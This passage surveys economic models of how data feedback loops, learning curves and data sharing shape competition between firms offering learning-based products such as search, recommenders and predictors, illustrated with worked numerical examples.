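Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, studied two firms whose costs fall as they sell more and that set prices for a sequence of buyers with different tastes. If the firms care either very little or a great deal about future profits, the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale, and its chance rises as its lead grows. Between these extremes, they constructed examples in which neither is true. When a longer lead does raise the leader's chance, learning makes the firms worse off, although society gains.

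A cost lead eventually disappears if costs have a floor and the trailing firm keeps selling. Suppose each firm's unit cost falls from $10 to $6 over its first 1,000 sales and then stays there. A leader with 5,000 sales has no lower costs than a firm with 1,000, so a rival that sells only ten units a month catches up after about eight years. In Cabral and Riordan's model, the trailing firm always keeps selling because some buyers strongly prefer each firm's product. Similarly, in the bandit theorems, a firm can do no better than the best option, and customers who choose at random keep the trailing firm supplied with data.

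Learning from customer data differs from learning by doing in several ways. It makes the product more valuable rather than cheaper to produce, so a firm that wins customers can raise its price. A firm can also use a customer's data to adapt the product to that customer, and can improve the product while people are using it. A rival that hires away a firm's engineers gets their know-how but not the firm's data.

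### Investing in quality when data make it cheaper

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models a market in which quality can rise without limit, so the leader always has room to improve.

1. Customers divide according to quality. If Δ is firm 1's quality minus firm 2's, firm 1's market share is (1 + Δ)/2. A lead of 1 wins every customer.
2. Data make improvement cheaper. Raising quality by x costs γx²/2 + αx(1 − D), where D is the firm's market share in the previous period. The number γ measures how hard it is to improve the product at all, and α measures how much data help.
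3. The firms take turns to invest. Each firm's revenue equals its market share, as for a free service that earns the same advertising income from every customer.

Suppose γ = 1 and α = 0.4, the firms start with equal quality, and each cares only about its current revenue. A firm's best investment is then ½ − 0.4 × (1 − D), or less if a smaller amount wins the whole market. The table shows the two firms over successive rounds, with firm 1 investing first in each.

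| Round | Quality added by firm 1 | Quality added by firm 2 | Firm 1's share after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 7 onwards | 0.10 | 0.10 | 95% |

The firms are identical except that firm 1 invests first. That gives firm 1 a few more customers by firm 2's turn, so firm 2 faces a higher cost and invests less. From round 6 on, firm 1 takes the whole market each time it invests, and firm 2 wins back 5%, which it keeps until firm 1's next turn.

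Prüfer and Schottmüller proved that almost every market of this kind tips to one firm if the competition lasts long enough. Over T periods, where T is even, neither firm ever gets the whole market only if the starting gap in quality lies in a range narrower than

2 / (1 + α/(2γ))^(T/2).

In the example, the range is less than 0.13 wide for 30 periods and less than 0.01 wide for 60, while the starting gaps at which both firms have customers span a width of 2. The main condition for tipping is therefore that α is above zero, meaning that data lower the cost of quality even slightly. If α is small, tipping takes longer.

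After the market has tipped, neither firm has much reason to improve its product. The losing firm gives up because it knows the leader can match any improvement at a lower cost, and the leader then has no rival to outdo. In the table, the quality added per round falls from 0.54 to 0.20. If the firms care enough about later profits, the leader usually pushes its rival out completely and then stops investing. This always happens when α is at least one half, because a firm without customers then pays at least as much for an improvement as it earns from it. If quality decays over time, the leader keeps investing a little.

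An entrant with the same technology as the incumbent wins the market only if it has more than half of the customers right after its first investment. With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, an entrant that starts from zero would pay 0.9 to match an incumbent with a quality of 1, which is 90% of what the whole market earns in one period. An entrant with better technology can win with a smaller share, but some still lose.

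The advantage can also spread to other markets. If data from one market help improve products in another, a firm that dominates the first has a reason to enter the second and may come to dominate it too. Prüfer and Schottmüller call this a domino effect.

These results depend on quality having no ceiling. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a ceiling, a trailing firm that always kept some customers would catch up, as in the learning-by-doing models. Their assumption is a better fit for a service whose task keeps changing, such as a search engine that receives new queries every day, than for one with a fixed task. They also leave out prices, so a firm without data can compete only by improving its service, which costs it more than it costs its rival.

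### Paying for early customers with low prices

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023), an incumbent and an entrant compete by setting prices in every period. The details here follow the 2020 working paper of the same title. Customers know how good both products are, and all choose the better deal. A firm's product has a basic value s, and learning adds f(N) after the firm has served the market for N periods.

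The winner is the firm with the larger sum s + L, where

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ·f(N+1) + δ²·f(N+2) + …].

L is an average of what learning will add to the product if the firm serves everyone from now on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to the next period compared with this one, so later periods count for less. A firm's current data matter less than they seem to, because the formula also counts what the firm has yet to learn.

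Suppose learning adds $6 to the product after one period, $9 after two, and $10 after three or more, and δ is 0.9. The incumbent has finished learning, so its L is $10. The entrant has no data, and its L is

6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.729 = $8.56.

The incumbent's data make its product $10 better today, but the entrant wins if its basic product is better by only $1.44.

The entrant wins customers by selling at a loss. Suppose its basic product is worth $22 to a customer and the incumbent's is worth $20, and serving a customer costs either firm $12. Learning has raised the value of the incumbent's product to $30. If the incumbent sells at cost, the lowest price it will accept, each customer is $18 better off. To match that, the entrant has to charge $4, which is $8 below its cost.

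| Period | Value of the incumbent's product | Value of the entrant's product | Entrant's price | Entrant's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $22 | $4 | −$8 |
| 2 | $30 | $28 | $10 | −$2 |
| 3 | $30 | $31 | $13 | $1 |
| 4 onwards | $30 | $32 | $14 | $2 |

The later profits, discounted to the first period, exceed the early losses by $5.59 per customer. If its basic product were worth only $21, the entrant would lose $4.41 per customer overall, so it would not try to win the market.

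The advantage an entrant needs depends on the shape of the learning curve as well as its height. If learning added $10 in total, but at a steady $1 per period for ten periods, the entrant would need a basic advantage of $4.14 instead of $1.44. In *Is knowledge power?*, an article for the economics consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright (2021) give smart thermostats as an example of a curve that flattens early. A thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first maker, now has strong competitors.

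They warn, however, that accuracy can level off as data grows while the product's value keeps rising. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of data and need far more to reach 99.99%, but most of its value to drivers comes from that last improvement.

This result depends mostly on firms being able to set prices. If both products had to be free, customers would compare $30 with $22 and choose the incumbent, and the entrant would need a basic advantage of the full $10. A trailing firm in the bandit models is in a similar position. For the result to hold, the entrant also needs someone to finance $9.80 of discounted losses per customer before it earns anything, and it has to know in advance how fast it will learn, which a firm that is still experimenting does not know.

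Hagiu and Wright proved that when competition has no end date, the firm that creates more total value, including the value of what it will learn later, wins. If competition has a fixed end and the learning curve flattens, the outcome favours the leading incumbent more than is efficient.

The loop may still leave customers worse off. In this model, they get only as much value as the losing firm would offer them. As the winner pulls further ahead, the loser has less reason to offer a discount, so the winner can raise its price by more than its product improves.

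Selling below cost also looks like predatory pricing, in which a firm takes losses to drive a rival out and then raises its prices. In the table, the entrant loses $8 on each of its first customers and its rival leaves the market to it, but the entrant sets the low price to learn. Cabral and Riordan's 1994 model includes a theory of predation for firms that can leave the market to avoid fixed costs. Their 1997 paper, *The learning curve, predation and antitrust*, refined the definition of predation and focused on how it affects consumers.

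### Learning from all customers or from each one

So far, each customer's data have improved the product for everyone. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning. Google Maps is an example, since data from each driver's phone improve the traffic predictions for all drivers. In within-user learning, a firm's data about a customer improve the product only for that customer, as with the thermostat.

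Within-user learning creates a switching cost, because a customer who changes firms has to start again with a product that has not learned from their data. It gives the firm no advantage with new customers. If the learning curves are the same, the same firm wins under either kind of learning, but it earns less under within-user learning because customers foresee becoming more dependent on the firm if they stay, so it has to charge them less.

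Language models adapted to one company are a recent example. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, argues that such a model improves as the company's employees use it, while nothing it learns passes to the general model. The company could therefore lose these improvements by switching providers, though its data do not help the provider win other clients.

When a product learns in both ways, customers' beliefs about each other can decide who wins, even if the product is free. A customer wants to join the firm that others will join, since their data will improve it, and cannot simply switch later without losing their own history. In the model, if both firms start without data but everyone expects others to choose the incumbent, the entrant is sure to win only if its basic product is better by at least

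δ × (the smaller of the two gains from learning).

The gain from within-user learning is a discounted average here, because it builds up with use. If across-user learning adds $2, within-user learning adds $3 after one use, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the entrant's product has to be $1.80 better to win. If either gain is zero, any advantage is enough to win. Hagiu and Wright suggest that Google Search benefits from this effect even though users can switch to Bing at no cost.

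In *Data-enabled learning*, their second Oxera article, Hagiu and Wright (2021) doubt that expectations about what others will buy matter in most consumer markets. They argue that people rarely understand how other customers' data improve a product, so buyers compare products as they are now. This makes entry easier than in markets such as video game consoles, where buyers know that they want the console others will buy. A trailing firm can also buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas a console maker has no substitute for console owners.

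### Prices as experiments

A firm can also use its prices to learn about its product or its market. In Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki's *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning* (1997) and *Experimentation in Markets* (2000), a new product of unknown quality competes with an established one, and buyers and sellers learn from each sale. The sellers set prices, so the newcomer can offer a discount to people who try its product.

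When firms set prices, there can be too much experimentation instead of too little. In the 1997 model, the new product at first sells more than is best for society, and later sells less. In the 2000 model, a single market produces too much experimentation, but the excess disappears as the number of separate markets grows. By contrast, the bandit theorems show that both firms avoid exploring under HardMax. One difference is that customers who accept a trial in the pricing models get a discount for it. Another is that everyone in those models sees how the new product performs, so losing a customer to a rival does not deprive a firm of data.

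Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady's *Price Dispersion and Learning in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly* (2003) models two firms that do not know whether customers see their products as close substitutes. Their sales reveal more about this when their prices are further apart. The firms deliberately charge different prices if the information is worth enough to them, and otherwise charge the same price and learn little. Here too, both firms learn from the same sales, so neither gains a data advantage.

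A firm's decisions can distort its own data even when it has no rival. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an example from airlines. An airline holds back some seats for travellers who will pay the full fare, and it uses past full-fare sales to decide how many. Suppose 40 travellers would pay the full fare, but 10 of them find a cheap seat. The airline records 30 full-fare sales and holds back only 30 seats for the next flight. This leaves more cheap seats, so more of the 40 travellers find one, and the airline's next estimate of full-fare demand is even lower.

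In this loop, as in the death spiral, the firm's own decisions distort the data it learns from. But the airline keeps its customers throughout, and it could escape the loop by accounting for travellers who bought cheap seats only because they were available. A locked-out firm cannot escape this way, because better analysis cannot make up for the missing customers.

### Bidding for data

If data are for sale, a trailing firm can get them without first winning customers. *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (Dong, Elzayn and colleagues, 2019) models two firms that can each offer to buy the same new dataset at a fixed price. If both offer, a coin toss decides which one gets it.

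They derive market shares from how often each firm's model makes mistakes. Suppose a customer leaves after a mistakes in a row, and a firm's error rate falls like m^(−r) as its number of data points m grows. Firm 1's market share is then

m₁^b / (m₁^b + m₂^b), where b = r × a.

Suppose b = 1, firm 1 has 200 data points and firm 2 has 100, so firm 1 has 67% of the market. A further 100 data points are for sale. If firm 1 gets them, its share rises to 75%. If firm 2 gets them, firm 1's share falls to 50%. When the price is low enough, both firms try to buy the data, and each has an even chance of getting it. Firm 1's expected share is then 62.5%, so the gap narrows on average.

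The trailing firm always gains more from the data than the leader would, in this case 17 percentage points against 8. With prices and revenue both measured in units of the whole market's revenue, the firms behave as follows:

- Up to a price of 0.17, both try to buy.
- From 0.25, neither does, and their shares stay the same.
- Between these prices, both may try to buy or neither may, and there is also an equilibrium in which each firm decides at random. At a price of 0.20, firm 1 would then try to buy 57% of the time and firm 2 would try 82% of the time, and firm 1's expected share would be about 60%.

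In the middle range, both firms would be better off if neither bought the data, but each fears that the other will. Dong and colleagues proved that the leader's expected share never rises in any equilibrium. The gap stays the same when neither firm buys, so their description of it as narrowing in every equilibrium is slightly too strong. Customers would be best off if only the leader bought the data, because most of them would then use a more accurate product.

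This result runs against the death spiral because the model gives the dataset to either firm with equal probability, however many customers each has. Dong and colleagues leave the case where data come from customers to later work, but their formula for market shares gives a rough answer if we assume that the 100 new data points arrive in proportion to market share.

| Value of b | Firm 1's share before | Firm 1's share after |
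|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 84.5% |

The gap narrows if b is below 1 and widens if b is above 1. An error rate that falls like m^(−1/2) is common in machine learning. At that rate, customers who leave after a single mistake give b = 0.5, while customers who leave only after four mistakes in a row give b = 2. Patient customers therefore make lock-out more likely. They seldom leave either firm, but they leave the more accurate one far less often, so it ends up with most of the market.

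### Sharing data with a rival

If exclusive data cause the market to tip, an obvious remedy is to make the leader share them. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, this prevents tipping entirely. When both firms have data on all customers, the second part of their cost, αx(1 − D), disappears. A firm with more customers can then no longer improve at a lower cost, so a lead in quality does not grow by itself. In the earlier example, each firm would add 0.5 to its quality at every turn, and firm 1's share would alternate between 75% and 50%.

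The effect of data sharing on welfare is less clear. Customers get better products, and more of them can use the firm they prefer, but two firms now pay for improvements instead of one. Prüfer and Schottmüller's calculations suggest that sharing is worthwhile when data matter a lot (high α).

Hagiu and Wright find that data sharing has another drawback even before it begins, because an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to attract customers with low prices. The table shows each customer's gain per period (the product's value minus its price) in their model with the flattening learning curve, when everyone knows the incumbent will have to share its data after the first period.

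| Entrant's basic advantage | Customer's gain without sharing | Customer's gain with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $13.59 in every period | $9 in the first period, then $18 |
| $2 | $18 in every period | $10 in the first period, then $18 |

With an advantage of $1, the entrant would never win without sharing, and the incumbent could charge more than its costs forever. Sharing costs customers $4.59 in the first period and gains them $4.41 in each later one. With an advantage of $2, the entrant would win without sharing, and its discounts would give customers the full $18 from the start, so sharing only removes the discounts. In this example, sharing helps customers when the entrant's advantage is below about $1.35. Between there and $10, it hurts them, because the entrant is close to winning or would win anyway. Above $10, the entrant wins at once and sharing makes no difference.

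Total value, which includes the firms' profits, does not fall in either case.

Privacy rules can have a similar side effect. Rules that reduce what a firm learns from each new customer slow down an entrant that has just begun learning but don't affect an incumbent that has finished. Rules that apply only to incumbents could help entrants instead.

Two papers from 2026 model whether competitors would share data without a rule requiring it. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models firms that can each choose what part of their data to give each rival. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a customer who visits will buy.

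Suppose that a firm with N data points has a precision of N/(N + 100), that market shares are proportional to precision, and that one firm has 300 data points and the other 100. Their precisions are 0.75 and 0.50, so they divide the market 60 to 40. If they pooled their data, each would have a precision of 0.80 and half of the market. The larger firm's profit, which is its precision times its market share, would fall from 0.45 to 0.40, so it would refuse to pool.

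Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose contracts that raise every firm's profit by the same percentage. In the example, the best such contract gives the larger firm all 100 of its rival's data points and the smaller firm only about 14 of the larger firm's 300. Both firms' profits rise by about 7%, and the market stays divided 60 to 40. They prove that such contracts always preserve the firms' relative market shares, and that no firm can gain from the best one by pretending to have less data. In tests on data from a hotel recommendation system, sharing helped most when the prediction task was hard or the firms started with similar amounts of data.

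A leader might well sign such a contract, but it would not help a lagging rival catch up. The model also covers only one exchange of data, so it does not show what happens when the larger firm keeps collecting more data from its larger share of customers.

In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) study firms whose machines improve with use, such as warehouse robots. Two identical firms decide whether to pool the data from their machines. Pooling makes both more productive, but they then produce more, which lowers the price. If the firms cannot change the size of their fleets, they will pool only if pooling raises the industry's total revenue.

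For example, suppose the firms produce 2 units in total without pooling their data and 3 with pooling. If the price is 10 minus the number of units, pooling raises revenue from 16 to 21, so the firms pool. If the price is 10 minus three times the number of units, pooling cuts revenue from 8 to 3, so they don't. Tong and Manea conclude that firms are least likely to pool data voluntarily in markets for necessities, where people buy little more when prices fall. They also consider mandatory sharing least likely to be beneficial there, although customers would gain from the lower prices. The firms in their model are identical, so there is no leader that could lock out the other.

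## Models of recommendation and prediction services that compete for users

In the bandit models, all customers want the same option and each chooses a firm once. People who use recommendation services have different tastes, and many use several services. Either difference can change the outcome of the competition. A firm that is worse on average may still be the best choice for some customers, and a returning customer may later benefit from an experiment that would only hurt a one-time visitor.

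### Feedback inside one recommender

A recommender can narrow its own data even without a rival, because it learns from choices that people made among the things it showed them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated this loop with the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The simulated customers made some choices from the recommender's top 20 and the rest on their own. The recommender retrained on these choices every month for two simulated years.

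On the Amazon data, sales became more concentrated as customers relied more on recommendations. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration and is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items account for almost all sales. With one of the eight recommenders tested, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. On the Last.fm data, the change was small. Each customer's own choices also narrowed over time, but this happened even when nobody followed recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the only cause.

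An item that the recommender stops showing resembles a locked-out firm, because it gets few new sales that could lead the recommender to show it again. The recommender itself loses no customers, because the simulated customers have no other service to use.

### Predictors that divide the customers between them

Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Competing AI*, studied several firms that each try to predict something about a customer, such as which restaurant the customer would enjoy. The firms use the same learning method and start with small random samples of customers. Customers then arrive one at a time. Every firm makes a prediction for the customer, who then chooses one firm. Only that firm gets the customer's data, including the correct answer.

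A customer is e^α times as likely to choose a firm whose prediction is right as one whose prediction is wrong. α measures how well customers can tell which firm suits them. At α = 0, they choose at random. At α = 2, a customer choosing between a right and a wrong prediction picks the right one 88% of the time.

The researchers ran this competition on three standard datasets, with neural networks and with nearest-neighbour predictors, which copy the answer from the most similar past cases. The firms were all about equally good at everything when customers chose at random, but they specialized when customers chose well. When four neural networks competed to recognize five hand gestures, three each became good at one gesture and the fourth at two, and all did badly on the rest. When eight networks competed to predict people's incomes, one came to specialize in men and another in women.

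Chance differences in the starting samples, rather than any plan by the firms, make a firm slightly better for one group of customers. More of that group then choose it, so it learns mostly about them. The same data feedback loop runs separately for each group.

Specialized firms predict less accurately for the population as a whole. For linear regression, Ginart and colleagues proved that if customers always choose the best prediction, the average error of k competing firms is, on some problems, at least 2k/(k + 1) times that of a single firm. This lower bound is 1.33 for two firms and 1.6 for four.

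Customers mostly see the predictions of firms that suit them, so they can still gain, but how much depends on the number of firms. With nearest-neighbour predictors on the gesture data, customers got the most accurate predictions when 16 firms competed. With a single firm they have no choice, and with too many firms each has too little data.

A small calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose one firm with all the data is right 90% of the time, while two firms with half the data each are right 85% of the time, independently of each other. Both are then right in about 72% of cases, and exactly one is right in 25.5%. Two firms serve customers better than one if customers pick the right firm in at least 70% of those split cases, which means they are about 2.3 times as likely to choose a right prediction as a wrong one. With a huge number of firms, each would have only its starting data and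 might be right 55% of the time. Customers would have to be about 7.4 times as likely to choose a right prediction before this market beat the single firm. Between these two values, the best number of firms is more than one but limited. (Ginart and colleagues give a range of 1.9 to 7.2 for the same figures, but their formula puts the lower end at 2.3.)

### Why a weaker firm keeps its customers

In this model, a firm that is worse overall still keeps part of the market. Suppose two firms are right 90% and 80% of the time, again independently, and customers always choose a right prediction if there is one. Only the first firm is right in 18% of cases, and only the second in 8%. In the other 74%, both are right or both are wrong, and customers split evenly, so the first firm gets 55% of the market and the second 45%. Under HardMax, where customers compare reputation scores, the first firm would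 get all the customers.

The difference comes from what customers know. In the bandit simulations, they see each firm's average record, which is the same for everybody. In Ginart and colleagues' model, they have some idea of which firm predicts correctly for them, so the weaker firm keeps getting data from people the leader serves badly. Ginart and colleagues suggest that later work let customers also consider reputation. They also tested a version in which customers return many times and learn from past recommendations which service suits them, and the services specialized there too.

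A firm can also specialize on purpose. In *A Market for Accuracy*, firms see each other's predictions and choose their own to win as many customers as possible. Each customer picks at random among the firms that predict correctly for them, and picks none if every firm is wrong. With two firms, each one's market share is the average of its accuracy and the share of customers for whom it alone is right.

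Suppose both firms run the same model, which is right for 80% of customers. They split those customers, so each serves 40%. One firm then switches to a model that is right for only 75% of customers, including 15% whom the first model gets wrong. Its share rises to (75 + 15)/2 = 45%. Its rival's share rises to 50%, because only the rival is now right for 20% of customers. Together they serve 95% of customers instead of 80%. The firm that switched gains customers but ends up with the smaller share, so each firm would rather have its rival switch, and moving first can be a disadvantage.

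This result involves no data feedback, since both firms have the same training data. Specialization requires only that customers differ and can tell which firm suits them, and the simulated bandit markets meet neither condition.

### Learning only from the customers who choose you

Specialization limits a firm to one part of the market. *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) analyses how firms come to specialize when they update their models after every customer. Each customer chooses a firm at random with probability ζ, and otherwise chooses the firm whose model has the lowest loss (prediction error) for them. The chosen firm then adjusts its model slightly to fit that customer. Su and Dean proved that, under standard assumptions, the models converge and each ends up fitting the customers its firm gets rather than the whole population.

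In one of their examples, customers' tastes are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Each firm also has a position on the scale, and a customer's loss is the squared distance to the firm they use. A single firm would settle at 0.5, where customers lose 0.083 on average. If there are two firms and customers always choose the closer one, the firms settle at 0.25 and 0.75, and the average loss falls to 0.021. But if the firm at 0.25 had to serve everyone, the average loss would be 0.146, much higher than the 0.083 with a single firm at 0.5.

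A firm can be locked out in this example if it starts far enough from customers' tastes. If one firm starts at 0.2 and the other at 3, well off the scale, every customer is closer to the first firm, so the second never gets any data and never moves. If 10% of customers choose at random, though, the second firm gets one customer in twenty, and their data gradually moves it towards the middle of the scale. Once it is below 1.5, people with tastes near 1 start to prefer it. The firms settle at about 0.28 and 0.72 and divide the market equally. A trailing firm here only has to differ from the leader to win customers, whereas in the bandit model it has to become better than the leader to win back those who follow quality.

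Su and Dean ran experiments on film ratings from 69,474 people and on US census records, which the firms used to predict whether a person had a job. When customers chose well, they got better service if each firm learned only from its own customers than if all firms learned from every customer, because shared data kept the firms from specializing. When customers often chose at random, sharing data served them better. As the number of firms rose, each became more accurate for its own customers and less accurate for the whole population.

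### The overspecialization trap

Customers who choose at random help a stuck firm because they are a fair sample of the population. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, by Adhyyan Narang, Dean and colleagues, instead assumes that a share τ of customers always use the firm they are used to, while the rest choose the firm with the lowest loss. The customers in the first group also ignore quality, but they bring their firm more of the same kind of data it already has.

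Suppose two navigation apps predict traffic delay as a weight times the length of the trip. Half of all drivers make 1 km trips with no delay and habitually use app 1. The other half make 10 km trips with a 10-minute delay and habitually use app 2. App 1 learns a weight of 0 and app 2 a weight of 1, and each is exactly right for its own drivers. Drivers who compare the apps therefore choose the same one as drivers who follow habit. App 1 would be off by 10 minutes on a long trip, but its data include no long trips. With a weight of 1, it would be off by only one minute on short trips and correct on long ones.

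If 10% of drivers instead chose an app by tossing a coin, and the rest chose the more accurate app, about 5% of long-trip drivers would use app 1. With squared errors, that is enough to move app 1's weight to about 0.84 and reduce its error on a long trip from 10 minutes to 1.6.

Narang and colleagues proved that the trap can be arbitrarily bad. If at least half of customers follow habit, then for any two levels of loss there is a market in which one model could serve everybody at the lower level, but some firm's model always ends up above the higher one (Theorem 2). They constructed these markets to show that the trap exists, so the result describes a worst case. The proof does not cover markets where fewer than half of customers follow habit, which may have several end states depending on where the firms start. In experiments with census records, film ratings and Amazon reviews, some firms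 still ended up with models far less accurate for the population than one trained on everybody, even when only 30% of customers followed habit.

### Asking a rival's model

A firm in the trap can learn about its rivals' customers by querying the rivals' models. Narang and colleagues propose that the firm draw descriptions of people from the whole population, collect rivals' predictions for them, and train on these predictions alongside its own customers' data. If it queries several rivals, it uses the median prediction. For example, app 1 could query app 2 about a 10 km trip and learn that the delay is about 10 minutes.

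The answers have to be good, and the researchers describe four situations in which they are.

| What the firm knows | What has to be true of its rivals | Whom it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about them | More than half of all firms have models close to the best one for everybody | All of them |
| Which firm is the market leader | The leader predicts well for everybody | The leader |
| A group of reliable firms | More than half of the group have models close to the best one for everybody | The group |
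| Which firm each customer prefers | Each firm serves its own customers well | The firm that customer prefers |

In the last situation, all the rivals may be overspecialized, because the firm asks each rival only about the people that rival knows best. In all four situations, the firm also needs to know the makeup of the whole population, but not the correct answers for the people in it.

Let p be the weight of the rivals' answers relative to the firm's own data, ε the loss of the best single model for everybody, and B the error in the answers. With enough answers, the firm's loss over the whole population is then at most a constant times

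(1 + 1/p) · ε + B.

A higher p improves this guarantee but can make the model worse for existing customers. If app 1 raised its weight to nearly 1, its predictions for its own drivers would be off by about a minute instead of exactly right.

In the census experiment, five firms competed and one of them queried the others. As p rose from 0 to 0.8, that firm's accuracy over the population rose from about 60% to 78%, one percentage point below that of a model trained on everybody. On film ratings, its loss fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. With only 5 answers, it reached 68% accuracy on the census data, and with 50 it reached 78%, though the full dataset covers 38,221 people.

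These results measure accuracy, not market share, so they do not show that the firm would win customers back. Its rivals would also have to let it query them. The same idea would give a firm in the bandit model limited help. A trailing firm that could see which option the leader gives its customers could copy it, but it would also copy a worse option if the leader were stuck on one.

### Customers who choose one firm and stay

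In the models so far, customers compare the firms' current products. If customers stay with a firm for a long time, they must also consider how much it will learn, which depends on how many others join. Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Nika Haghtalab model this in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*. Two firms each choose a bandit algorithm. Every customer then chooses a firm, stays for the whole period and receives many recommendations. Each firm learns from all its customers.

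A good algorithm's regret over T recommendations is roughly √T. Someone who is a firm's only customer and receives 10,000 recommendations therefore loses about 100. If 100 customers share the firm, it makes a million recommendations and loses about 1,000 in total, or 10 per customer. (The paper gives √(NT) for N customers, which is the loss of all of them together.)

Suppose all 100 customers are with firm 1, whose poor algorithm gives each of them a loss of 90. Firm 2 offers the best algorithm available, but a customer who moved there alone would lose 100, so nobody moves. If all 100 moved together, each would lose only 10.

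Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the quality customers get in equilibrium can be anywhere from what the best algorithm could give a lone customer to what it could give all customers together (Theorem 2). Quality can never fall below the lone-customer level (Theorem 3), because a rival could then win customers one by one. An entrant therefore has to offer a lone customer more than the incumbent offers each member of its full customer base, and any data the incumbent collected earlier make this harder.

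In this lock-out, customers know that the entrant's algorithm is better, but they stay with the incumbent because each expects the others to stay, as in Hagiu and Wright's model of customers' beliefs about each other. Unlike in the death spiral, the entrant does not lose because of a bad run or an unlucky reputation. The theorems do not determine which equilibrium a real market would reach, and they assume that customers cannot switch later. If customers care only about their first recommendation, the range shrinks to a single point, because nobody's data can improve that recommendation.

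### When both firms learn from everybody

Sharing data would remove the incumbent's advantage, since a customer who moved alone would still benefit from everyone's data. But it would also give customers a reason to avoid experiments. Suppose a trial lowers the payoff of the customer who receives it by 0.1, and its result raises the payoff of each of 100 customers by 0.01, for a total gain of 1.0. A customer whose firm never experiments benefits from the other firm's trials without undergoing any, so a firm that does its fair share of experimenting loses customers to one that does less.

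Jagadeesan and colleagues studied competition between two firms in a problem with one safe option, whose reward everybody knows, and one risky option, which is either better or worse than the safe one. In some cases where both firms use the same algorithm in equilibrium, customers always get less than the best algorithm could give them (Theorems 4 and 5). They still do at least as well as a lone customer would with the best algorithm, as long as other customers' data never make a firm's recommendations worse (Theorem 7).

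Customers do better when firms share data than in the worst equilibrium with separate data, but not as well as in the best one. Prüfer and Schottmüller found that sharing prevents the market from tipping to one firm. Jagadeesan and colleagues add that it may leave both firms exploring, and so learning, too little.

### Customers who use both firms

In the model of Cao and colleagues, a customer moves freely between two content platforms. Each platform can show mainstream content, which all customers enjoy equally often, or one of two kinds of niche content, of which the customer prefers one. The platform does not know which kind the customer prefers and can learn this only by showing niche content.

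Suppose the customer likes 70% of mainstream content, 80% of the right niche content and 20% of the wrong kind. A platform that is 70% sure of the customer's taste can expect them to like its niche content 62% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). A greedy platform would therefore show mainstream content, and switch to niche content only when it was at least 83% sure. A platform that looks ahead would switch when it was less sure than that, because it will learn from the customer's reaction.

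How much lower depends on the discount rate, which measures impatience. A monopolist uses its own discount rate, while competing platforms have to use the customer's. The table applies the formula from Cao and colleagues to these figures.

| Market | Discount rate | Lowest confidence at which the platform shows niche content |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 1 (the firm's) | 64% |
| Two platforms, patient customer | 0.6 (the customer's) | 58% |
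| Two platforms | 2 | 71% |
| Two platforms | 5 | 76% |
| Two platforms, very impatient customer | 20 | 80% |
| Two platforms, customer cares only about the next item | Unlimited | 83% |

Competition reduces exploration if the customer is less patient than the firms and increases it if the customer is more patient. Cao and colleagues consider the less patient customer the usual case online. Both platforms become greedy, as in Theorem 4.2, only in the last row, because that customer, like the theorem's one-time customers, has no stake in what the platform learns.

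A platform that experiments exactly as much as the customer would want can still lose them permanently. If its rival has become certain of the customer's taste and pleases them 80% of the time, the platform could not do better even if it learned everything about them. The customer stops visiting the platform, which then learns nothing more about them. But the customer loses nothing, because the platforms' equilibrium recommendations are the best possible for the customer given what everyone knows, as Cao and colleagues proved (Proposition 5). In the bandit simulations, by contrast, the locked-out firm may be the one that would have served customers better.

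Cao and colleagues also use the model to predict that an established platform should start to recommend more mainstream content when new competitors enter its market, as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube did when they began to compete with TikTok in short videos. They do not test this prediction on data from any of these services.

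## Evidence from web search and other deployed services

Whether the data feedback loop locks firms out in practice depends on two things that researchers can measure separately: how much more data improve a product, and how many customers a better product attracts. Together they give the strength of the loop. Suppose a firm loses 1 percentage point of market share, and the resulting loss of data costs it another g points. Losing those g points costs it a further g², and so on, for a total loss of

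1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

An initial loss of 1 point grows to 2 points if g is 0.5, and to 1.01 points if g is 0.01. The loss grows without limit only if g reaches 1.

Under HardMax, g is very large when two firms are close in quality, which is why a modest lead in data could determine the outcome of the simulated markets. g is small, and the spiral stops almost immediately, if customers barely respond to quality or quality barely responds to data.

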